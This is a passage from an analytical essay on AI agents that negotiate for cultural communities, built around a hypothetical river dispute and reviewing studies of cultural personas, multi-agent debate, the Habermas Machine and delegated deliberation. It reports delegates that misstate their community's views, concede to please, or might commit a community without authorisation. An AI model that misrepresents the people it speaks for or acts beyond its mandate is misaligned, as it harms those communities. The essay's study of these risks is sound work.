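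None of these comparisons matched models to people by culture, and apparently no published study has done so for negotiations in conversation. KODIS would allow a modest comparison of this kind, since its participants also rated their own culture on dignity, face and honour. A researcher could give a model a participant's ratings instead of a personality, then compare the model's reaction to an insult with the participant's. The results would be weak evidence about East Asia, because few participants came from there.

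### Synthetic agents for six small societies

The study that comes closest to matching models with people by culture uses simple games instead of conversation. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja built "synthetic cultural agents" for six small societies, including the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. Software searched the web for information on each society, and a model turned the most relevant passages into a profile of its economy, kinship and values. GPT-3.5 then played the games as a representative member of each society.

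For the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing, the researchers asked each agent whether it would make, and whether it would accept, every offer from 0 to 100 per cent of a day's wage in steps of 10, repeating each question 100 times. They compared the answers with field experiments on real members of five of the societies. Four of them show the pattern:

| Society | People's most common offer | Offer the agent most often agreed to make | People's refusals of offers up to 20% | Agent's refusals of offers of 10% and 20% |
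|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 30% | 60% | 43% | 87% |
| Machiguenga | 15% | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 25% | 60% or 70% | 0% | 75% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 50% | 60% | 0% | 79% |

González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the agents qualitatively resemble real people, but the table only weakly supports this. The Hadza refused low offers most often among both the real people and the agents. However, the Aché agent refused them nearly as often as the Hadza agent, while real Aché refused nothing, perhaps partly because they seldom received low offers. The paper's text reports that the Hadza agent refused low offers significantly more often than the Tsimané and Machiguenga agents, but its detailed comparison shows a significant difference only from the Machiguenga agent.

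Without a profile, GPT-3.5 refused almost every offer of half or less. The profiles therefore brought the agents somewhat closer to real people's behaviour, but most still behaved more like the model's default than like people in the society.

The dictator game is simpler, because the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives. Real Tsimané most often gave half. The Tsimané agent agreed to give half only 3 times in 100, and to give nothing 21 times. But the six agents together rejected about 97 per cent of the proposed divisions. A real dictator has to choose a division, but these agents could reject them all, so we can't tell from their answers what they would have given.

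The few resemblances could also come from published accounts of the experiments. Well-known journals published many of the human results between 2000 and 2008, so GPT-3.5's training data probably included them. The profiles could also have included descriptions of the experiments found by the web search. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not meet the standard of keeping the human results out of the training data. The poor match suggests that the model was not simply reproducing the published figures, but it could still have picked up that the Hadza refuse low offers, the clearest resemblance in the results.

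The agents' explanations suggest that they relied on a society's reputation. The Hadza agent refused 6 dollars out of 10 because taking more than the other player would violate equality. Real Hadza also have a strong ethic of sharing, but in the dictator game they most often gave between nothing and 10 per cent. The researchers say that people from WEIRD societies wrote most of the text behind the profiles, and suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected. These would add members' own words, but songs that praise sharing may be no better than the existing text at predicting what people do with a day's wage.

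A stronger test, which the researchers propose, would record the prediction before anyone runs the human experiment. The Yanomami of the Amazon would suit this test because there seem to be no published results for them in these games. The researchers' Yanomami agent refused 91 per cent of offers between 10 and 30 per cent. Even if real Yanomami did the same on average, the agent would not show how they differ from one another, because its 100 answers are repeated answers from one representative person.

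### The style that succeeds between models

A delegate that bargained just like the villagers might still do badly, because its opponent would be another model. Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition to find out what works when models negotiate with each other. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest).

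Warm agents reached more deals and left the other side more satisfied. They also earned more points in the tenancy and job talks, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another, but this was because they closed more deals. When talks ended in agreement, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more.

Whether warmth is an advantage therefore depends on what happens without a deal. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 per cent of its talks at 50 points each, and a colder one closes 60 per cent at 60 points. If they score nothing when talks fail, the warm agent does better, averaging 45 points to the colder one's 36. But if the upstream village can fall back on the elders' existing turns, worth 40 points to it, the averages become 49 and 52, and the colder agent does better. A company that chooses a delegate by its record in the competition could pick the wrong one for this village.

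Warm agents thanked the other side more often, used more positive language and put things more tentatively. This style may partly suit some honour cultures, since the words about trust and help that were associated with good agreements in Egypt also sound warm. Words about strength and reputation were associated with less one-sided agreements among the Egyptians in the study by Gelfand and colleagues, but with more one-sided ones among the Americans. In the competition, dominance did not make deals more likely, so a developer who improved an agent by testing it against other models might remove the firm language that some communities expect from whoever speaks for them. This is a guess, because the competition did not compare cultures and used only one model.

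The competition's scoring also rewarded agents for reaching agreement in fewer turns, which penalised negotiators who spent the first few building trust. The opposing models gave the satisfaction scores, which correlated at 0.54 with human ratings of the same agents. That figure combines all the human participants, so it doesn't show whether the models' ratings would match those of people from an honour culture.

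The agent with the best combined results prepared at length before it spoke. It was instructed to work out its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted, and to keep this analysis hidden. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its talks and left its opponents more satisfied than nearly all the other agents did. The Egyptian results concern what people say to each other, not how they prepare, so an upstream delegate could do the same analysis in private and still speak as the elders do. Its developers would have to ask villagers whether it did, because a good record against other models would not show this.

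## How a model's values enter the agreement itself

Even if each delegate speaks as its community's elders do, the two communities still need a way to reach an agreement. Their delegates could split the difference or argue until one gives way. The communities could ask another model to judge, count the votes of several models, or have a mediator draft the terms. A model's default values can tilt the result under any of these methods, even if the procedure treats both sides alike.

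### Splitting the difference between the wrong positions

Suppose a scale for who should control the water runs from 0 (the community allots all of it) to 1 (individuals own all of it). The upstream villagers' true position is 0.2 and the downstream villagers' is 0.8. Both delegates run on a model whose default is 0.8, and that default makes up 30 per cent of whatever position a delegate states:

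stated position = 0.7 × true position + 0.3 × model's default

The upstream delegate then states 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The downstream delegate states 0.8, because its community's position is the same as the model's. Splitting the difference gives 0.59, but the midpoint between the communities' true positions is 0.50.

| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Position the delegate stated | 0.38 | 0.80 |
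| Distance from that position to the agreement | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Community's true position | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Distance from that position to the agreement | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The upstream community gave up almost twice as much as the downstream one. The agreement still looks fair when compared with the opening statements, because each delegate moved by 0.21. But the upstream delegate had misstated its community's position by 0.18 before the talks began, and the even split carried half of that error into the agreement.

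The 30 per cent figure is invented, and real errors won't follow such a neat formula. Errors can also go the other way. A delegate that exaggerated how traditional its village is, and opened at 0.1, would lower the result to 0.45.

Models can be drawn to even splits. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes a game in which negotiating agents share resources for joint projects. Two agents disagreed over a scarce resource and settled on a safe 5/5 division without fully comparing the more valuable plans open to them. On the river, an equal division of August's water might similarly end the talks before anyone asked whether the upstream side needs its water in the first week and the downstream side in the last.

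### Judges, votes and open debate

If each community submits a final draft and a model chooses between them, that judge's own defaults can affect the choice. Suppose the upstream draft stands at 0.4, the downstream draft at 0.7, and the judge's default at 0.8. The judge may rate the downstream draft as more reasonable simply because it is closer to what the judge would have written. The choice of judge can therefore determine which draft wins, and the judge models in the study of five debating cultural personas disagreed widely.

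A majority vote among copies of the same model strengthens the leaning they share. If each copy independently prefers tradable water rights 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five copies will prefer them 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 copies 98 per cent of the time. Adding voters reduces random error, but here it does so by treating the minority view as error. Using models from different developers would help only where their defaults differ, and they mostly lean the same way on the subjects that the cultural map covers.

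The voters could instead represent the communities, but then the larger side wins. A model that only drafts a compromise may also favour the larger side. *PoliCon* (Zhaowei Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build political consensus. It reports, among other behaviours, that models put the dominant party's position first instead of uniting smaller parties.

In an open debate with no judge or vote count, the delegates argue until they agree, so the result depends on which delegate gives way more easily. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, studied why models fail to maintain cultural personas in simulated debates between cultures. They compared what each agent said during the discussion with its private answers before and after. The same comparison could help to distinguish a concession from contamination. If the upstream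 delegate accepts tradable rights but still reports in private that the elders want turns, it has made a concession. If its private answer has changed as well, the talks have altered its account of the village.

Agreement between two models is weak evidence that their debate went well. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, argue that consensus, majority votes and scores from judge models can all miss cases where one agent dominates, where agents agree in order to please, or where they settle too early. They propose also measuring the discussion, including how responsive the agents are and how unequal their influence is. These measures would detect a delegate that gave in to everything, but not the problem with the 0.59 agreement, because both delegates moved equally far.

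### The Habermas Machine and the mediator's draft

A mediator can avoid some of these problems by asking people for their views directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind built one called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

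Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combined these rankings in a simulated election, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants criticised the winning statement in writing, and the system used their criticisms to draft and select a revised one.

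The researchers compared the machine's first statements with those of human mediators, who were participants who had some training and were promised a bonus. People preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. People in other groups preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time, so the chance to object helped. The groups also became less divided, as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. The gap didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

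To see how the machine treated minorities, Tessler and colleagues had software place each opinion and each statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement:

statement = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

Minorities had somewhat more influence over the revised statements than their numbers alone would give them. They made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the minority's position is 0.2 and the majority's is 0.8, the statement moves from 0.63 to 0.58 after people criticise it.

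People's own opinions moved the other way. In groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. This may be ordinary persuasion, but it would mean that a small community got better wording while some of its members adopted the other side's view.

Weighting people by their numbers is reasonable when citizens of one country are forming a common view, but it suits the two river communities less well. If upstream villagers were 29 of every 100 people in the valley, a statement weighted by population would lie much closer to the downstream position, even though neither community has agreed to let the other outvote it. A mediator would need to treat the communities as two parties, each of which can refuse.

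Tessler and colleagues also looked for political bias in the model and found no significant link between how often its statements leaned towards one side and how many people moved to that side. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on several questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42 to 57 per cent, which would be surprising if the model had simply been spreading liberal defaults.

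However, the test for bias measures only how much a statement agrees or disagrees with a proposal. If the question were whether the communities should share the river by a fixed schedule, the machine could write a statement exactly halfway between supporters and opponents that still described each share as an individual's property. The test would show no bias toward either side, and participants might object to the wording only if they noticed it.

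*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) identifies three parts of the machine that could introduce this kind of bias: the drafts, the predicted rankings and the rule for combining them. The original system prevented exact duplicates but had no other mechanism to make the drafts reflect the range of opinion in the group. If it writes 32 drafts that all assume individual ownership, no voting rule can select one that doesn't.

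The predicted rankings could be less accurate for people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language, which would make their votes less reliable. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them. The voting rule is the easiest part to inspect and change. Researchers tested an earlier version of the system with rules that ranged from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person.

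Others object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. The designers reply that people can endorse a statement because it fairly records their disagreement. A draft could say that the communities disagree about who owns the water but accept the same schedule for August, which would be a good outcome for the villagers upstream. But a system that selects for endorsement can also reward vagueness, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that in large groups it might produce short, bland statements.

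All the participants lived in Britain and discussed British politics. Tessler and colleagues see no reason the results should depend on distinctively British conditions, but they did not test a mediator between communities with different languages and ideas of property.

### A negotiation between eight regional agents

Zhang and colleagues used the phrase "value contamination" to refer to judges and votes, and they designed a procedure that uses neither. They also wanted to avoid open debate because they expected the less represented culture to concede.

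The researchers first built delegates for eight countries, one from each region of the cultural map: the United States, Denmark, Spain, Russia, Mexico, China, Thailand and Iraq. For every World Values Survey question, they created a set of training examples in proportion to each country's answers. If 62 per cent of a country's respondents said yes and 38 per cent said no, a set of ten would contain six examples of yes and four of no. A language model expanded each answer into an open question and a reply of two or three paragraphs, with reasons and illustrations. The researchers then trained versions of Llama 3.3 on the resulting 150,000 or so examples.

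This preserves some of the disagreement within each country, which a one-line persona would lose. But the survey supplied only the position in each example, and a model wrote the reasons for it. Iraqi respondents ticked answers such as "very important", but they did not give the arguments that the Iraqi agent learned to make. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit the model's influence by checking the examples for several problems, including a "westernization/modernization bias".

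The agents' scores on Hofstede's dimensions give reason to doubt the researchers' report that the finished agents captured each country's distinctive characteristics. On individualism, the Iraqi agent scored 97, the Chinese agent 64, the American agent 50 and the Danish agent −13. The researchers had to choose a constant to adjust the scores, but they added the same one for every country, so it cannot explain the order. Because the Iraqi agent scored as more individualist than the American one, a negotiation between them is a poor test of what happens when a collectivist culture meets an individualist one.

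Each agent entered the talks with one or more guidelines, such as "Respect Family Decisions", and gave each a weight to show how much it emphasised it. The agents then proposed new guidelines, which the researchers scored with a utility function:

U = α × consistency + β × acceptance + γ × novelty

The weights α, β and γ were in the ratio 5:5:2. All three terms depend on the textual similarity between guidelines. Software converts each guideline into a vector, a long list of numbers, and two guidelines have a similarity of 1 if their vectors point in the same direction. Consistency is the new guideline's similarity to the agent's own opening guideline. Acceptance is its average similarity to the other side's guidelines, with more weight given to those the other side emphasises. Novelty is 1 minus its similarity to the closest of the agent's earlier guidelines, which discourages repetition.

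Consistency and acceptance appear to count equally, but novelty upsets the balance. When an agent that started with one guideline makes its first new proposal, the opening guideline is the only earlier one. Novelty is then exactly 1 − consistency, so the utility becomes:

5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × (1 − consistency) = 2 + 3 × consistency + 5 × acceptance

Similarity to the other side's position now raises a guideline's score more than similarity to the delegate's own. Suppose the upstream delegate can propose a guideline with a similarity of 0.8 to its opening position and 0.6 to the downstream one, which scores 7.40, or one with similarities of 0.6 and 0.75, which scores 7.55. It would choose the second, although that gives up 0.20 of similarity to its own position to gain only 0.15 with the other side. The rule applies equally to both delegates, so it needn't favour downstream,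 but it pushes both to move further than the equal weights suggest.

The agents can't score every possible guideline, so Zhang and colleagues adapted a method called policy-space response oracles, which starts with a short list of strategies and extends it. In each round, software calculates weights for the guidelines already on the list that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could raise its utility by changing only its own weights. Each agent states its weighted position in words, looks for weaknesses and gaps in the other's position, and generates several new guidelines. The agent then adds the one with the highest expected utility if the gain is large enough. The talks end when neither agent adds a guideline.

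### The results against consultancy and debate

The researchers collected 457 contentious questions on subjects such as family roles, religion and national sovereignty, and ran negotiations for seven of the 28 possible pairs of countries. They compared their procedure with two alternatives. In "consultancy", each agent reconsidered its answer after seeing the other culture's position, with no further exchange. In debate, the agents replied to each other over several turns until they reached a consensus.

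| | New procedure | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, China and Iraq | 90.9% | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| Acceptance, United States and Iraq | 83.3% | 20.3% | 28.3% |
| Acceptance, Russia and Mexico | 84.5% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| **Acceptance, overall** | **83.9%** | **38.9%** | **41.0%** |
| Values unchanged, China and Iraq | 53.2% | 52.0% | 51.4% |
| Values unchanged, United States and Iraq | 53.8% | 48.9% | 44.8% |
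| Values unchanged, Russia and Mexico | 56.4% | 53.5% | 56.3% |
| **Values unchanged, overall** | **56.4%** | **50.0%** | **50.0%** |

The acceptance figures are less decisive than they look, because nobody was asked to accept anything. The researchers used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a piece of text. They calculated how unlikely each agent found the other's answer, then took the difference between the two numbers. The main text of the 2025 paper defines acceptance as the final difference divided by the initial one. By that definition, lower would be better and the new procedure would have come last. According to an appendix, however, the percentages are the share of topics on which the difference shrank.

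A smaller difference doesn't mean that the agents have become more acceptable to each other. Suppose their perplexities for each other's answers are 10 and 20 at first, and 30 and 30 at the end. The difference has fallen from 10 to 0, so the topic counts as a success, although each agent now assigns the other's answer a lower probability. A fall from 10 to 9.9 would count just as much. The measure also fits badly with the paper's claim that debate reached a high level of agreement, since by this measure debate succeeded on only 41 per cent of topics.

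The second half of the table shows how well the agents kept their original values. The researchers labelled each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values, then counted how many labels stayed the same. The new procedure preserved 5.6 of the ten on average, compared with 5.0 for the alternatives. It did no better than debate when the agents represented Russia and Mexico. More than four labels in ten changed under the new procedure, although Zhang and colleagues say that it maintains the agents' initial cultural stances.

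Some of those changes may be harmless, since a shorter answer mentions fewer values. Length could also have affected the comparison between methods. The paper prints the answers under all three methods for only one question. There, the agents in consultancy and debate start with long paragraphs and end with a few sentences, while under the new procedure their opening answers are already short. If this was typical, the opening answers in consultancy and debate had more labels that could disappear as the answers got shorter.

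The paper's main evidence on fairness is a chart for the United States and Thailand. It plots each final position by its distance from the two agents' initial positions, and a diagonal line marks where the distances are equal. Results from the new procedure fall near the line. Consultancy left the agents close to where they had started, and debate moved the results towards the American agent's initial position. The debate result is the clearest reported case of a Western position prevailing in talks between cultural agents.

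But the chart measures fairness from the positions the agents stated, and the same comparison made 0.59 look perfectly fair on the river. If the Thai agent's opening answers were already closer to the model's defaults than Thai people's views are, a result on the diagonal would still favour the United States. To rule this out, the researchers would have to measure the distances from Thai and American people's own views on each question.

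### Why an equilibrium need not be fair

Zhang and colleagues say their procedure offers "theoretical guarantees of fairness" because it seeks a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium guarantees only that neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose the two communities each claim some of ten days of August water. If the claims add up to ten or less, both get what they claimed, and otherwise neither gets any. A claim of five days each is an equilibrium. A claim of nine days by downstream and one by upstream is also an equilibrium, because upstream would lose its single day if it asked for more, but few people upstream would call that split fair.

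The equilibrium also depends on the utility function, which here measures wording. "The water belongs to the families who farm the land" and "The water does not belong to the families who farm the land" mean opposite things, but software of this kind can rate them as very similar. A guideline could therefore get a high acceptance score even if the other community would reject what it says. The equilibrium also covers only guidelines that the agents thought of, so if neither delegate proposes that a household with a lost harvest should go first, the outcome cannot include that rule.

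Two of the paper's worked examples show how hard it is to recognise a fair result. The first concerns whether leaders should publicly criticise another country's immigration policies that affect their own citizens. In the debate, the American agent began and ended with yes, while the Iraqi agent moved from no to yes, adding that the criticism should go through diplomatic channels. Under the new procedure, both agents ended with no, and both gave most weight to respect for sovereignty (0.62 and 0.61). Zhang and colleagues see the debate as domination and their own result as a consensus that imposes neither culture's values. But that consensus matches the Iraqi agent's usual answer, just as the debate's outcome matched the American agent's.

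The two runs also started from different positions. Before the new procedure began, the American agent had already qualified its support for speaking out by expressing respect for other countries' sovereignty, and the Iraqi agent had allowed an exception for human rights violations. The agents therefore started closer to agreement than in the debate, which makes the comparison between the methods less convincing.

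The second example asks whether parents in societies that value group harmony should have full control over their children's upbringing, including their careers and relationships. The weight each agent gave to its opening guideline changed as follows:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American agent: Respect Personal Autonomy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Iraqi agent: Respect Family Decisions | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

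By the end, the Iraqi agent gave most weight (0.60) to a new guideline about considering both cultural values and individual freedoms. The American agent still gave personal autonomy and individual rights a combined weight of 0.84. Although both agents followed the same rules, the Iraqi agent conceded much more, at least on this question.

In its first answer, before the American agent had argued with it, the agent trained to represent Iraq said that bringing up children should respect "both the wisdom of parents and the autonomy of the child". Some Iraqis would surely agree with this compromise, but so would many Western parents, and the procedure treated it as the Iraqi position. This could be a case of a delegate that opens at 0.38 for a community at 0.2, though only Iraqi survey answers to the same question could confirm that.

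*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the work, calls the procedure Nash Consensus Negotiation and adds large-scale human studies to the numerical measures. It reports that the procedure produces better and more balanced agreements than the alternatives and reduces assimilation towards WEIRD values. Human judgements are an improvement on text similarity, but how far they can establish acceptance depends on who the judges were and what they were asked. Only Thai readers can say whether they would accept what an agent agreed to in Thailand's name, though others can judge whether the agreement looks balanced.

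The final version also reports that further training on the negotiations reduced cultural distances by up to 95.53 per cent. In the 2025 version, such training moved agents from different cultures closer together on the cultural map, and towards traditional values. If the new figure refers to the same kind of distance, two agents that started 4 units apart could end up 0.18 units apart. That might be useful in a mediator, but agents meant to represent different cultures would be nearly interchangeable, and each would start its next negotiation from the last one's compromise.

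### Why debate can move agents that rarely drift

The debating agents shifted towards the American position, while Atif and colleagues found that personas' values rarely drift. The different tasks in the two studies could explain this apparent contradiction. Atif and colleagues' personas only had to discuss a topic and could disagree throughout the conversation. The debating agents continued until they reached a consensus, so at least one of them had to change its position.

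The studies also measured different things. Atif and colleagues' judge rated each persona's general outlook, while Zhang and colleagues tracked the answer to one question at a time. A delegate can concede a question about immigration and still seem traditional overall. The judge's five-point scale could also hide small movements. If the river scale had five equal steps, a delegate that moved from 0.42 to 0.58 would stay in the middle step and count as perfectly stable.

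Zhang and colleagues attribute the movement to Western values from pretraining, which they think survive the cultural training and resurface under pressure. That is plausible, but an agent could also give way because it has learned to be agreeable, and the American agent might have argued more forcefully. Testing a pair such as China and Iraq would help to separate these explanations. If both agents moved towards answers that neither had started with, but that the model favoured before cultural training, that would point to the model's defaults.

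Drift may not be rare in every setting. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered three models towards one of two competing values and compared the first and last turns of each conversation. Models steered by prompts reverted most strongly towards their usual preference when both the instruction and the user favoured the value the model was less inclined to express. Steering lasted better when it acted on the model's internal activity instead of its prompt.

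The study also tested models instructed to favour one value while the user favoured the other. When the choice was between self-direction and security, the instructed value prevailed on average in all three models, but in two of them it was strong early on and weakened well before the end. An average over the whole conversation would not have shown this decline, which matters because a delegate is most likely to agree terms in the last turns.

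How much the parties differ may also matter. Huang, Zhao and colleagues, in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, simulated communities of agents that talked freely and wrote their own constitutions. Diverse values made the agents' values more stable, but extreme differences made the communities unstable. Zhang and colleagues chose their questions because those questions deeply divide cultures, so their agents may have been closer to that extreme than Atif and colleagues' personas were.

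A delegate can therefore misstate its community's position at the start and then concede more during the talks. Suppose the upstream village's true position is 0.2, its delegate opens at 0.38, and the debate ends with both sides at 0.7. The outcome is 0.5 away from the village's true position. The delegate conceded 0.32 of that during the debate, which anyone could see by comparing its first and last messages. The other 0.18 came from misstating the village's position in the first message, which only the villagers could have pointed out.

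## Who may speak for a community, and how it could check its agent

A delegate that perfectly predicts what the village would accept still needs the village's permission to accept it, just as a neighbour who knows exactly what price you would take for your field still needs your permission to sell it. The villagers could therefore check everything their delegate plans to say, find no mistakes, and still object to its signing anything.

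### Standing for people and acting for them

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished in 1967 between standing for people, as a portrait or a typical villager might, and acting for them, as a lawyer does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, we judge a representative who stands for people by resembling them on how accurate the resemblance is, and one who acts for them on whether she serves their interests. Pitkin treated separately how a representative gets the position (authorisation) and whether people can punish her for ignoring their wishes (accountability).

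Researchers' accuracy tests measure only how closely a model resembles the members of a community. A model that does well on them is like a typical villager whom nobody has asked to negotiate. A lawyer from the capital may resemble nobody in the village and still act for it, because the village hired her.

When choosing human representatives, organisations have confused speaking as a member of a community with speaking for it. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, describe consultations under REDD+, a UN programme that helps developing countries protect their forests. In Uganda, non-governmental organisations sorted local people into groups such as farmers, bricklayers and charcoal dealers, then invited "representatives" who had no mandate from those groups. In Nigeria, organisers chose villagers they considered typical. A typical villager can speak from her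 own experience as a member of her community, but if she speaks for the community, her words commit everyone in it.

Townsend and Lupin set out the usual philosophical account, in which a group speaks through someone only if the group intends to make the statement and authorises that person to make it, and the person knows both. So if the delegate offers two days of August water before the village has decided anything, the village has made no offer, even if it was likely to agree.

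An accurate model could make this mistake more tempting, because a ministry might treat the model's answers as a consultation and never visit the village. When colleagues kept asking an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia what Aboriginal people wanted, he would answer, "You need to go out and ask Aboriginal people yourself." The village could tell its delegate to give a similar answer to any question the villagers have not settled.

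The other side has responsibilities too. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, argues that an audience can make someone a group's informal representative just by treating her as one. That representative can influence what outsiders believe about the group, but she needs the group's authorisation to make concessions for it. The downstream community should therefore ask for evidence that the villagers approved the offer of two days' water before relying on it.

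### The case for speaking up anyway

Some problems remain even when a community has authorised its representative. The philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, points out that an authorised representative still interprets what people want, unless she only reads out a text they have given her. She also argues that a speaker's social position affects the meaning of what she says, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have often reinforced their oppression.

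One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote semi-fictional accounts of Native Canadian women's lives in the first person. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked her to step aside because her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed. Nobody had questioned her intentions. A language model given a cultural persona is also an outsider writing as "we", and if it writes fluently, it might reduce demand for what the villagers would write themselves.

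But refusing to speak for others can harm them too. Alcoff describes a well-known theorist who came to lecture on the politics of postmodernism. He said that as a white man he could not speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and talked about architecture instead. The audience was disappointed, and Alcoff asks whether such silence abandons a responsibility that comes with privilege. If nobody could mention people without their authorisation, herders who were away with their animals would be left out of the river talks.

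Salkin lists situations in which an outsider may be the better representative. For example, the group's members may be shut out of the meeting, ask for an outsider, or risk serious harm by identifying themselves. A woman upstream who wants her own turn at the water but fears her family's reaction might prefer that a model raise the matter without naming her.

Alcoff's answer depends heavily on whether speaking for people empowers them. Hinterberger (2007), in *Feminism and the Politics of Representation*, objects that somebody then has to decide what counts as empowering, and that well-meaning outsiders too easily assume they know. A model with liberal defaults might treat one tradable right per adult as an obvious gain for women upstream, even though some of them might prefer a turn that nobody can pressure them to sell after a bad harvest.

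A model could reasonably raise questions and objections for absent people without conceding anything on their behalf. For example, it could say that some households are away with their herds and may object to a proposed schedule. That leaves the herders free to disagree, which they wouldn't be if the model accepted the schedule for them.

### Habermolt: agents that deliberate and report back

Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents deliberate for their users. Its builders describe it in *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, May 2026) and more briefly in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, July 2026). When they wrote the May paper, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

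The process has three stages, which the builders call representation, aggregation and revision. In the representation stage, an agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a lasting text file, its "memory". The agent then checks the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets, joins those where it judges that it has enough information, and writes a short opinion based on its memory. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about that topic.

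In the aggregation stage, agents read one another's opinions, propose statements that the group might share, and rank all the proposals. A voting rule called the Schulze method compares the proposals in pairs to find a winner. When a new proposal arrives, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking, so until the agents next look at it, each user has a recorded view on a text that neither the user nor the agent has read.

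In the revision stage, users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and the site recalculates the result immediately.

The builders acknowledge how much the interview can influence a person's answers. In a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s, they say, a parent asked about children's mental health online leans towards a ban, but the same parent leans against one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. They give no figures for this. In the river case, an interviewer could likewise ask a farmer whether the elders treat everyone fairly, or whether outsiders should change how the village shares its water. The agent also chooses what to record and how to interpret a vague answer.

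Agents that skip the interview on the topic seem to produce more uniform opinions. Low and colleagues used software to score how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, with 1 meaning no detected difference. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same words. Opinions based on longer memories were slightly more alike. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

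The winning statements tend to be bland. The researchers compared the site's method with nine others on ten deliberations. One of the nine was a single model told to write a specific statement. Two judge models rated, from 1 to 5, how easily a policymaker could act on the results. They gave the site's statements 2.2 and 1.5, and the specific ones 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers conclude that agents do not recognise the specific statements as their own, but that depends on the judge. One judge preferred the specific statements to a simple summary for 26 per cent of agents, and the other did so for 87 per cent. Neither figure includes users' own verdicts.

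Revision is the weakest stage. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only eight had ever revised one. Low and Duys say they first designed revision as an afterthought and now consider it the most important part. Their explanation for the low number is that people don't check an agent when the outcome will change nothing. That is plausible, and villagers whose harvest depended on the result would presumably check more often. But Low and Duys warn that if people never return, the agent ends up reflecting the company that made its model.

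To bring users back, the site sends a weekly email about the action most likely to have misrepresented them. A model picks that action by comparing what the agent did with the agent's memory of the user. This can catch an agent that departs from its memory, but probably not errors in the memory itself. Correcting the memory changes what the agent writes in future, but its old opinions stay in place until the user finds and edits each one. The site also can't distinguish a user who is fixing an error from one who has changed her mind.

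Low and Duys accept that learning what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for them. Habermolt users at least choose to have an agent, whereas a village has to decide collectively, and some of its members may not want one.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A village that wants help from a model doesn't have to let it agree to terms. The chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues offers some evidence about which kind of help to choose.

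| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| How often players used it to make an offer | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in the group's gains, as a share of the possible maximum | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21 per cent of players wanted no AI at all. Many of those who preferred the adviser said they liked keeping control.

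The evidence for the delegate is weaker than the last row suggests. The researchers tested three kinds of help, which gave them three chances of a fluke, and correcting for this raised the delegate's p-value from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison groups, which had no AI and reached 53.7 per cent of the maximum, also came from an earlier experiment.

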